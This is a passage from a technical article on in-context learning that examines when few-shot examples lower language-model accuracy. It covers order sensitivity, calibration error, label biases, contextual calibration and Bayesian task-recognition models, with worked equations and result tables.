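The two-point average is a standard deviation, while GPT-3's 39-point swing is the distance from worst to best, so comparing them doesn't show how much the problem has shrunk. Standard deviations on AG News with eight examples allow a closer comparison. Zhao and colleagues measured 7.8 points for the 2.7B GPT-3 and 2.6 for the 175B. The models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 2.7 points when the order of examples changed and 2.8 when the selection changed. So models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters are now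 about as steady on this task as the largest GPT-3 was in 2021, and the best of them are three times steadier. Part of the improvement may come from the balanced labels, which Zhao and colleagues' example sets lacked.

The effect on other tasks also ranges from negligible to serious. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tried ten random example sets on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for Gemma 2 9B on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and 5.7 points for Llama 3.2 3B on SciTail, an inference task built from science exams. Both figures are for the number of examples that worked best for each model.

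The number of examples can also greatly affect accuracy. On MNLI, an inference task with three labels, Phi-4-mini's performance collapsed with one to five examples, and with one example it gave every item the same label. With 15 examples it reached 80.7% accuracy, about the same as the much larger Gemma 2 (80.9%), so a test that stopped at five examples would have badly underestimated the model.

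*OptiSeq* (2025) reports that accuracy on text classification varied by about 17 points over the six possible orders of three examples. If that is the gap between the worst and best orders, it corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly seven points, well above the average that Li and colleagues found. Using more examples may reduce this variation. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), the spread over five random orders stayed low on classification tasks, but it grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks, where the examples include worked solutions.

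Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of the order effect on an easy task. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on SST-2 prompts with 16 examples, then tested each prompt in eight orders. On average, 97% to 99% of the eight answers matched the most common one. Agreement can't fall below 50% with two labels, and these models had been trained on this task, so the result is weak evidence of how models without that training would behave. After similar training on maths word problems, agreement was only 44% to 68%.

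Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the whole block of examples to different places in the prompt on ten open models. In question answering, putting the block at the end of the user's message changed over 30% of the predictions without making more of them correct. That is a reliability problem for anyone who acts on single answers, such as a moderator deciding about one post. Larger models were less affected.

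None of these experiments covers the strongest current models. Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and Claude because of cost. Even a spread of two or three points is enough to reverse many published comparisons of prompts.

### Whether the model's confidence gives a warning

An unreliable prompt would do less harm if the model's own probabilities exposed it. A user could then discard the doubtful answers, or the whole prompt. This requires good confidence calibration: of the answers to which the model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be right. (This is not the contextual calibration that Zhao and colleagues proposed.)

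The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model labels 20 reviews. Eight answers have confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.65, and four of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. The other twelve have confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.95, and nine are right, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 8/20 × 0.15 + 12/20 × 0.20 = 0.18.

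A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. For example, one that guesses at random between two labels and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE near zero. Adding examples to a prompt can therefore raise both accuracy and ECE. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) often saw both rise when they added the first few examples.

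The paper's most striking result is probably a mistake. For Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, the published table shows accuracy on CB rising from 55.2% with no examples to 69.8% with eight, while ECE rises from 0.016 to 0.127. But all six accuracies in that row, from zero to eight shots, are identical to those the paper lists for the original LLaMA-7B on RTE. Also, the other zero-shot accuracies on CB are multiples of 1/56, which fits a test set of 56 items, but 55.2% is not.

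Other rows of the same table show the pattern without this problem. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, with ECE in brackets:

| Model and task | 0 shots | 1 shot | 2 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, CB | 57.1 (0.051) | 66.8 (0.176) | 66.3 (0.172) | 64.8 (0.181) |
| Mistral-7B, CB | 50.0 (0.063) | 64.3 (0.330) | 72.5 (0.228) | 79.3 (0.144) |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 56.3 (0.058) | 95.8 (0.133) | 94.1 (0.086) | 96.9 (0.052) |
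| Alpaca-7B, SST-2 | 73.0 (0.139) | 86.8 (0.068) | 93.9 (0.025) | 95.2 (0.026) |
| Alpaca-7B, AG News | 81.0 (0.043) | 79.3 (0.123) | 71.0 (0.190) | 83.2 (0.065) |

With eight examples, the CB score of Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations, rose eight points, but its calibration error more than tripled. Mistral's calibration error on CB rose sharply with one example, then fell partway back with more. Alpaca on SST-2 is a clear exception, since examples improved both its score and its calibration.

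A higher ECE can come from underconfidence rather than overconfidence. With one example in the prompt, Mistral was right on 95.8% of SST-2 items. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence could account for at most 0.042 of its ECE of 0.133. The rest must be underconfidence, which is much less dangerous.

Alpaca's result on AG News is worrying because its probabilities became less reliable as its accuracy fell, which is when users most needed a warning. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy by ten points and more than quadrupled its expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE would have stayed near 0.04 if the model's confidence had fallen as much as its accuracy.

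Some of this calibration error can be corrected. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on SST-2 with one example, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.223 to 0.176 at best. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter by the same factor. A method that also replaces the rescaled values with their averages in each bin reduced the ECE to 0.004. Both methods need labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

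### With only one prompt to try

Someone who can try only one prompt needs to know how likely it is to do worse than no examples at all. If few-shot scores follow a roughly normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the zero-shot score is *z*, that probability is

$$P(\text{worse than zero-shot}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On RTE, four examples raised the 175B GPT-3's mean accuracy from 57.8% to 58.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. The mean went up, yet about 47% of such prompts would do worse than zero-shot. On CB the mean gain was nearly 15 points, but the spread was so wide that about 22% would still lose. On SST-2, with a gain of 22 points and a spread of 3.3, the risk was negligible.

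The same calculation applies to newer models with smaller spreads. Li and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 2.3 points when they changed the examples. With that spread, a mean gain of one point leaves about one prompt in three below zero-shot, and a mean gain of five points leaves fewer than one in fifty. These estimates are rough and may understate the risk of very low scores, because a prompt that makes the model repeat one label can score much lower than a normal curve would predict.

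A user with extra labelled texts can use them to compare several orders of the examples. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 to 32 random orders on a labelled development set achieved over 98% of the best order's accuracy on classification tasks, and that about 250 labelled texts were enough. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, a search through 128 orders raised accuracy from the 32.6% average to 63.7%. The best order for one maths dataset did no better than a random order on another.

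## The view that examples bias the model towards certain labels

Reordering four labelled reviews adds no information about sentiment, yet it changed GPT-3's accuracy by up to 39 points. The simplest explanation is that the order changed how readily the model answered "Positive" to any review at all. To see how that would work, split the model's preference on a test item *x* into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})} = s(x) + b$$

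The first part, *s(x)*, depends on the test item. The second, *b*, is the label bias, which depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model's training. The model answers "Positive" when the sum is above zero. If *b* is large and positive, the model labels nearly every review positive, even if *s(x)* is still higher for good reviews than for bad ones. On this view, examples lower accuracy when they push *b* further from zero than it was with the zero-shot prompt.

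With one SST-2 prompt that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that many negative reviews passed the usual 50% threshold. A threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy with the same probabilities. GPT-3's probabilities therefore separated good reviews from bad ones, and most of its errors came from the threshold.

GPT-5.4's collapse on contract clauses looks similar, since it answered "yes" to nearly all of them when the prompt had examples. But the number of "yes" answers doesn't show whether the model still gave "yes" a higher probability on the clauses where it was correct.

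### Majority label, recency and common token bias

One of the three biases Zhao and colleagues identified in GPT-3 is majority label bias, a preference for the label that appears most often in the prompt. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model four SST-2 examples, varying the mix of labels and the order, and counted its "Positive" answers on a test set with equal numbers of each class. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model usually favoured it heavily. A single example's label is always the majority, and they traced GPT-3's drops in accuracy from zero-shot to one-shot to the model repeating that label.

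The same thing happened outside classification. On a fact-retrieval task, where the model completes statements about facts such as where a person was born, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time.

Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. Two positive examples followed by two negative ones made the model strongly favour "Negative", although the labels were balanced. Recency can also outweigh the majority label, as when three positive examples followed by one negative produced nearly 90% negative answers. (The paper prints this prompt as "P P N" but gives its share of positive examples as three quarters, so it must have had four examples.) On a fact retrieval task, the model overused the answers of the first two examples by about 8 points each, the third by 14 and the fourth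 by 16.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict label names that are common in its training text. DBPedia's 14 classes have equal numbers of articles, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to predict a label name more often if it was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 14 names.

That last measurement came from zero-shot prompts. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates majority label and recency bias, which come from the examples, from common token bias, which is built into the model. So a zero-shot prompt isn't neutral either, and examples can cancel an existing bias as well as add one. This may explain why the two reviews worked well only when the positive one came last. If the model already leaned towards "Negative", ending on the positive review would have offset that bias, and ending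 on the negative one would have made it worse.

### Contextual calibration, step by step

If *b* is the same for every test item, a researcher can measure it by replacing the test item with something meaningless. Zhao and colleagues built contextual calibration on this idea. In their illustration, the prompt has two examples, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), with "N/A" as the test item. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.

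The correction takes three steps:

1. Score the empty item with the same examples and template. Here that gives 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative".
2. Score the real test item, and divide each label's score by that label's score on the empty item.
3. Choose the label with the larger result.

Suppose a review scores 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative". Then

$$\frac{0.55}{0.618} \approx 0.89, \qquad \frac{0.45}{0.382} \approx 1.18$$

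These become about 0.43 and 0.57 when rescaled to add up to one, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, the procedure amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In terms of the first equation, it estimates *b* as log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48, and subtracts it.

With a fixed two-label prompt, calibration moves the cut-off but can't change the ranking of the test items. If calibration restores accuracy, label bias was the problem. If it doesn't, either the empty item gave a poor estimate of *b*, or the examples damaged *s(x)*, the part that depends on the test item.

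The estimate can be poor, because it depends on what replaces the test item. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty item and 74.2% with "N/A". Zhao and colleagues chose the average over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string, which gave 79.0%. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

### What calibration did for GPT-3

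The table gives GPT-3's accuracy after calibration, averaged over the same five sets of examples as the uncalibrated scores.

| Task | GPT-3 size | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 71.4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 75.8 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| AG News | 2.7B | 63.2 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| AG News | 175B | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 38.8 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 44.3 |
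| TREC | 175B | 57.4 | 75.7 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 38.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| DBPedia | 175B | 59.7 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| CB | 2.7B | 50.0 | 33.0 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| CB | 175B | 48.2 | 51.8 | 60.7 | 65.0 |
| RTE | 2.7B | 49.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| RTE | 175B | 57.8 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 65.5 |

Before calibration, the small model's SST-2 accuracy peaked at one example and then fell below its zero-shot score. After calibration, it rises with each increase in the number of examples, from 71.4% to 82.0%. On DBPedia, one example lowered accuracy by 10 points before calibration but raises it by 23 points afterward. Across all 18 few-shot comparisons, calibration reduces the number in which the small model does worse than zero-shot from 11 to four. It also removes the one case in which the large model did worse, and shrinks that model's odd 15-point drop on TREC between four and eight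 examples to three points.

The best evidence for the label-bias view is that calibration removed most of the cases in which examples lowered accuracy, even though it adds no knowledge of sentiment or topics. It also raised the small model's zero-shot accuracy on SST-2 by 14 points, which confirms that the prompt without examples was biased too.

Some drops remain after calibration. The calibrated small model scores 3.6 points lower with one example than with none on AG News, 2.0 lower on TREC and 17.0 lower on CB. Zhao and colleagues write that calibration removed the one-shot drop in three of four cases, but that count fits the table only if calibrated one-shot scores are compared with uncalibrated zero-shot scores. When both are calibrated, only the DBPedia drop disappears.

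The losses on AG News and TREC are about 1.3 and 0.6 standard errors, small enough to be chance. The loss on CB is about five standard errors, and calibration did not improve the one-shot score there, which was 33.8% before and 33.0% after. Both scores are about what random guessing among three labels would get. Either "N/A" is a poor substitute for a pair of passages, or one example left this small model unable to do the task, which a shift in label preference doesn't explain.

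On TREC, the method may also have missed part of the bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it looks only at the first token of a label name, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation".

### Skewed examples in later models

The mix of labels in the prompt also biases models newer than GPT-3. *BiasICL* (2025) reports tests on skin lesion images and chest X-rays, using models that take both images and text. As the share of examples with a positive diagnosis rose, with the total number of examples unchanged, the models' positive predictions rose almost linearly.

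The bias seems to weaken as models improve. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, repeats the four-example SST-2 test and finds that the predicted label depends less on the majority label in the prompt for larger and instruction-tuned models. This fits the GPT-3 results, where calibration on SST-2 helped the 2.7B model much more than the 175B model when the prompt contained examples.

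Recency bias can still be extreme in small base models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used eight examples, seven of which had the same label, which was wrong for the test items. Accuracy was 100% when the one example with the right label came last and zero when it came first.

A skew doesn't always work in both directions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt:

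| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judges | 56.5% | 63.5% |

A majority of "yes" examples raised the acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but an equal majority of "no" examples did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the skewed prompt led to 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections.

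Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards "yes", so "no" examples had to overcome that bias before they could have any effect. Their figures barely support this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The asymmetry was also measured with only one set of examples in each direction, and the "yes" set had a different mix of question types. Still, question types are unlikely to explain the 30-point jump, since the judge's scores differed by only about nine points between them.

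Accuracy can hide a change in label preference. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* reports that adding examples changed GPT-4o's accuracy at telling active from reflective learners by only two points, but reversed its preference from reflective to active. With the examples, it recognised 55 of 80 active learners and only 30 of 73 reflective ones. On another pair of styles, the few-shot prompt led it to label 112 of 114 "sensing" learners correctly and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones.

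### When the prompt has one example

When a prompt has only one example, order can't vary, and majority label bias and recency bias both favour that example's label. If these biases matter, accuracy should depend on which label the example has. Dikaios and colleagues tested this with their five models on three inference tasks.

For four of the five models, the example's label made a significant difference on at least one task. On MNLI, both Llama models and Gemma 2 did better after an "entailment" example than after a "neutral" or "contradiction" one (*p* between 0.015 and 0.047). The fifth model, Mistral 7B, showed no significant effect on any task.

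This doesn't yet prove a label bias. Dikaios and colleagues suspect that entailment examples simply carry more useful information, and that would also raise accuracy. The proportions of the model's answers are a more direct test. For these they used the total variation distance between the predicted shares *p* and the true shares *q* of the classes:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\,|p_c - q_c|$$

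A distance of zero means that the model used each label as often as it was correct overall. MNLI has equal numbers of its three labels, so a model that always gave the same answer would have a distance of 0.667. Two models came closest to the true proportions with no example at all:

| Model on MNLI | Zero-shot | Entailment example | Contradiction example | Neutral example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
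| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.260 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.607 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.122 |

A distance of 0.607 is possible only if one label received about 94% of the answers. So a single neutral example made Llama 3.2 choose the same label almost every time, although we can't tell which label from the distance alone.

Examples can also correct a bias. On the same task, an entailment example reduced Llama 3.1 8B's distance from 0.141 to 0.007, while a neutral example raised it to 0.296. We would expect this if the zero-shot prompt was already biased and the example shifted that bias in one direction or the other.

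However, a model can classify items better even when its label proportions move further from the true ones. Llama 3.2's macro F1 rose from 39.5 without examples to 45.4 with an entailment example, although its distance from the true proportions grew slightly. At the best setting for each model and task, prompts with examples had a higher F1 than zero-shot prompts in all 15 combinations. Picking the best setting afterwards favours the few-shot prompts, but the pattern shows that a worse label balance need not cancel the other benefits of examples.

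### AG News topics with no example

AG News has four topics, so a prompt with fewer than four examples leaves at least one topic without an example. If a model favours the labels it has just seen, it should underuse the missing ones. This could explain part of the drop that Dwivedi and Soni found in Llama 3.3 70B. They also ordered the examples by class, so the eight-example prompt ended with consecutive examples of the same label. On SST-2, ending a prompt this way biased GPT-3 towards the repeated label.

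This reading is an inference from the experiment's design. Dwivedi and Soni don't report how often the model chose each topic at each shot count. They instead propose that examples prompt the model to deliberate when it would otherwise just name the topic.

Liu found that few-shot prompts can do much worse than zero-shot prompts when the examples leave out a class. In one test, three base models labelled descriptions of dogs, with dog, cat, bird and fish as the possible labels. With no examples, all three models got at least 80% right. With eight examples covering all four labels, they got between 78% and about 90% right. When none of the eight examples had the label "dog", accuracy fell to 1% for Pythia-1B, 44% for Llama 3.2 1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B.

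The effect must have been weaker on AG News. If Llama 3.3 70B had used only the labels in its examples, its macro F1 on these 200 articles could have been at most about 11 with one example, 39 with two and 68 with three. It scored 75.7, 63.5 and 71.5, so it often chose topics missing from its examples. One likely reason is that the instruction listed all four topics, whereas Liu's prompts showed the labels only in the examples.

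Missing classes also can't explain the whole curve, because Llama 3.3 70B still scored 13 points below zero-shot with eight examples, enough to include two from every topic. Recency might account for some of that loss. But Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini had no significant losses on the same test, so an explanation based on label bias must also account for why Llama was so much more susceptible. Counts of each model's answers by topic would resolve much of this uncertainty.

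### Bias that remains when the examples are balanced

Balancing the labels removes majority label bias by definition, but a model can still favor one label. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tests whether models can identify light-verb constructions, such as "take a walk", with one example of each class in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B labeled too many phrases as light-verb constructions, while Qwen 2.5 labeled too few. The larger GPT-OSS-20B was more balanced.

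Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied such failures on a larger scale. They call it label collapse when a model gives the same label almost regardless of the test item. They tested five models on sentiment and safety tasks with 20 pairs of label names. Three were diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several rounds, and two were ordinary language models, which write from left to right. All five have 8 or 9 billion parameters.

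With eight SST-2 examples in alternating order, four of the five models, including both ordinary ones, labeled 88% to 91% of the reviews "positive", although half were negative. The prompt had equal numbers of each label and ended with a negative example, so majority label bias would produce no preference and recency bias would favor "negative". When the label names were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" every time.

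Much of this bias existed before the examples were added. In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model already favoured the same label with no examples, so the examples had failed to correct an existing preference. Common token bias doesn't seem to explain this preference, since the models favoured the more common word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed clearly in frequency, as expected by chance. The preference seems to depend on the particular model and word pair.

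In other cases, the examples created the bias. The diffusion model iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe" without examples. With four or more examples, it answered "unsafe" for every item in all 51 tests, across four label orders. None of the three biases that Zhao and colleagues described predicts this.

Contextual calibration rebalanced only 16 of the 45 collapsed cases. A later method, which subtracts the average score over the whole set of test items, rebalanced all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. The first equation fits those 36 cases well. All test items shared one shift, and the underlying scores still separated the classes. Contextual calibration had often estimated that shift poorly from its meaningless test item, though it restored accuracy in one of the other nine cases. None of the corrections that Guo and Yuan tried worked in the remaining eight, which suggests that the scores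 no longer distinguished the classes.

On four-class AG News, contextual calibration repaired only 49 of 894 collapsed cases. Many of the collapsed cases used label names unrelated to news, such as shapes or colours. With "world", "sports", "business" and "technology" as label names and at least 12 examples, Llama 3 collapsed in none of 15 tests and Qwen3.5 in three. With four shapes as label names, each model collapsed in ten.

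These rates may depend heavily on the template. Guo and Yuan note that an earlier version, with an extra space after "Answer:", produced biases in different directions. Their near-chance SST-2 results are far below the 96.9% that Mistral-7B reached with eight examples in the confidence calibration study discussed earlier. So balanced examples can leave a strong label bias, but a model of this size usually does better on film reviews.

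## The view that a few examples can point the model to the wrong task

The one large loss that remained after contextual calibration was on CB, where the small GPT-3 still did much worse with one example than with none. With four examples, its accuracy was higher than its zero-shot score. The single example may have misled the model about the task.

A labelled example can fit several tasks. The review "I checked my watch every ten minutes" with the label "Negative" fits judging sentiment, spotting complaints about length, or answering "Negative" every time. On this view, the model learned many tasks in training, and the examples mainly help it identify which one the user wants (task recognition). Learning a new rule from the examples (task learning) takes more of them. A few examples lower accuracy when they make a wrong task seem more likely than it did with the instruction alone.

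### Translation with GPT-3

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made an early version of this argument in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a few sentence pairs can't teach French, so the pairs in a translation prompt must direct GPT-3 to a skill it already has. If so, a good prompt with no examples should work just as well.

They tested this on French-to-English translation with two GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, which they took to have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. One prompt used OpenAI's format. The other was a plain template with "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" after it. The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

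| Prompt | Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| OpenAI's format | Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain template | Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Plain template | Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the plain template, adding one example lowered each model's score by more than five points, and ten examples only brought the scores back to about their zero-shot level. Reynolds and McDonell read the one-shot output and found content from the example leaking into the answer. GPT-3 treated the example as the start of a continuous story, so it took the example's meaning to be relevant to the next sentence.

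In OpenAI's format, one example raised both scores by more than five points. This fits the idea that examples identify the task. The example helped because this weaker format had not made the task clear. With the plain template, which had already made it clear, the example was only a distraction.

The evidence is thin, though. Reynolds and McDonell ran only one translation task, and they don't report how much the scores varied with different examples or how many leaks occurred. Their zero-shot prompts also didn't match the best few-shot result. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, five points above Reynolds and McDonell's best score with Curie.

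*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) describes a clearer case of a model doing the wrong task. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, the same question in Korean, and then an English question about the colour of a banana. They wanted GPT-3.5 to translate the banana question into Korean, but it answered the question instead, saying in Korean that bananas are yellow.

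That is a good answer to a different task, and a prompt with no instruction can reasonably be read that way. Such a mistake would be harder to notice in classification, because a model that has inferred the wrong task may still answer "Positive" or "Negative", which looks like an ordinary error.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized the idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept that governs how its text unfolds. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

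The model then does the same with a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it infers the biography concept and predicts "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

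Examples change the second factor, the weights. If the weight concentrates on the right concept as examples are added, the model performs the task without learning anything new.

A few-shot prompt is also a strange document. After "German", a real biography would go on to physics, not to Gandhi. These jumps between examples are improbable under any concept, so they add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still reaches the lowest possible error, in the limit of infinitely many examples, if each example carries enough information to outweigh the noise. For every rival concept θ, the right concept θ* must satisfy

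$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here *L* is the length of an example in tokens, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of each token differ between the two concepts. The terms on the right bound the noise from the start of an example and from the separator before it. Both sides refer to a single example, so longer examples can make a failing prompt meet the condition, but more examples can't. The theorem also doesn't establish what happens with only one or four examples.

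Xie and colleagues trained small language models on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) generated from five concepts. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token from each. The researchers then tested the models with 0 to 64 examples in the prompt.

Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples made no difference to a model trained on only one concept, and they did not help when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. So these models were recognising tasks from training rather than learning new ones. As with GPT-3, the order of the examples mattered, and rearranging four of them changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

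Xie and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts beat few-shot prompts in some settings, especially when they lowered the entropy of the transitions so that each next step was nearly certain. With 12 concepts and very low entropy, few-shot accuracy started below the zero-shot level but could recover as they added examples.

They guessed that the "distracting prompt structure" caused the initial loss. This is sensible, because a jump from one example to the next looks almost impossible when nearly every other step in the text is predictable. But they didn't test the guess, and it differs from the wrong-task view because a distracting structure would do harm even if every example pointed to the right task. It should also matter less for instruction-tuned models, which were probably trained on many prompts with examples.

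### One misleading example, worked through

Suppose a model considers only two tasks. Given the instruction alone, it puts a probability of 0.7 on the right task and 0.3 on a wrong one. The user then adds an example that is four times as likely under the wrong task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right task becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4} = \frac{0.7}{1.9} \approx 0.37$$

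Suppose also that the model gets 95% of test items right when it does the right task and 50% when it does the wrong one. If it follows each task as often as its probability suggests, expected accuracy without the example is

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 81.5\%$$

With the example, accuracy is about 67%, even though the example's label is correct. A second example of the same kind would lower the probability of the right task to 0.13 and accuracy to about 56%. A model that always chose the likelier task would do worse, with its accuracy falling from 95% to 50% after the first example.

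A better instruction protects against this. If the instruction had led the model to give the right task a probability of 0.97, the same misleading example would lower it only to 0.89, and accuracy would fall by less than four points. The wrong-task view therefore predicts that adding examples will reduce accuracy less when the zero-shot prompt names the task and lists the labels.

Later examples can correct the error if they favour the right task. Three examples that are each twice as likely under the right task as under the wrong one would raise the right task's probability from 0.37 to 0.82. But if the examples keep favouring the wrong task, accuracy stays near 50% however many the user adds, unless something other than this kind of updating improves it.

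### Re-weighting, shifting and early ascent

Lin and Lee developed a model to explain early ascent, in which error rises with the first few examples and falls as more are added. OpenAI had reported this pattern for GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more.

In their model, a task consists of an average input *μ* and a rule *w* that turns an input *x* into a label *y*. The rule is linear, so *y* is *w* times *x* plus noise. Tasks in the training data form clusters. Cluster *m* has a centre (*μ_m*, *w_m*) and a weight *π_m*, its share of the training data. The examples in the prompt follow a task (*μ\**, *w\**), which need not be the centre of any cluster.

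An optimal predictor uses the examples in two ways. The first is re-weighting, which changes how probable each cluster is:

$$\tilde\pi_m \;\propto\; \pi_m \, c^{\mu}_m \, c^{w}_m$$

The factor $c^{\mu}_m$ measures how well the cluster fits the inputs, including the test item, and the factor $c^{w}_m$ measures how well it fits the labels. This is the calculation from the worked example, with the evidence split into two parts.

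The second is shifting, which moves the rule of every cluster towards the rule in the examples. When the input is a single number, the remaining gap after *k* examples is

$$\tilde w_m - w^* = \frac{w_m - w^*}{1 + \delta_w \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i^2}$$

where $\delta_w$ is the variance of rules within a cluster divided by the variance of the label noise. The prediction for a test item *x* is then $x \sum_m \tilde\pi_m \tilde w_m$. Re-weighting corresponds to task recognition and shifting to task learning. When clusters are tight, so that $\delta_w$ is small, re-weighting takes effect within a few examples while shifting has barely begun.

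The early ascent theorem says when re-weighting goes wrong. For each cluster, Lin and Lee define a distance from the examples:

$$D_m = \frac{\|\mu_m - \mu^*\|^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\left((w_m - w^*)^\top \mu^*\right)^2 + d\,\tau_x^2\,\|w_m - w^*\|^2}{2\sigma_y^2}$$

The first term is the mismatch in the inputs and the second is the mismatch in the labels. The symbols $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ stand for the input and label noise in training, $\tau_x$ for the spread of the inputs in the prompt, and *d* for the number of input dimensions. The cluster with the smallest distance is the one that re-weighting selects. The theorem has two conditions:

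1. The zero-shot error is lower than the error from following the selected cluster's rule alone.
2. The clusters are tight enough, in both their inputs and their rules.

If both hold, there is some number of examples at which the error is higher than with none.

Lin and Lee's simplest case has two clusters of equal weight. Inputs are around +1 and the rule is −1 in the wrong cluster, while inputs are around −1 and the rule is +1 in the right one. The examples have the wrong cluster's inputs, around +1, but follow the right cluster's rule, +1. The label noise $\sigma_y$ is 2, and $\sigma_x$ and $\tau_x$ are both 1. The formula gives a distance of 1 for the wrong cluster and 2 for the right one.

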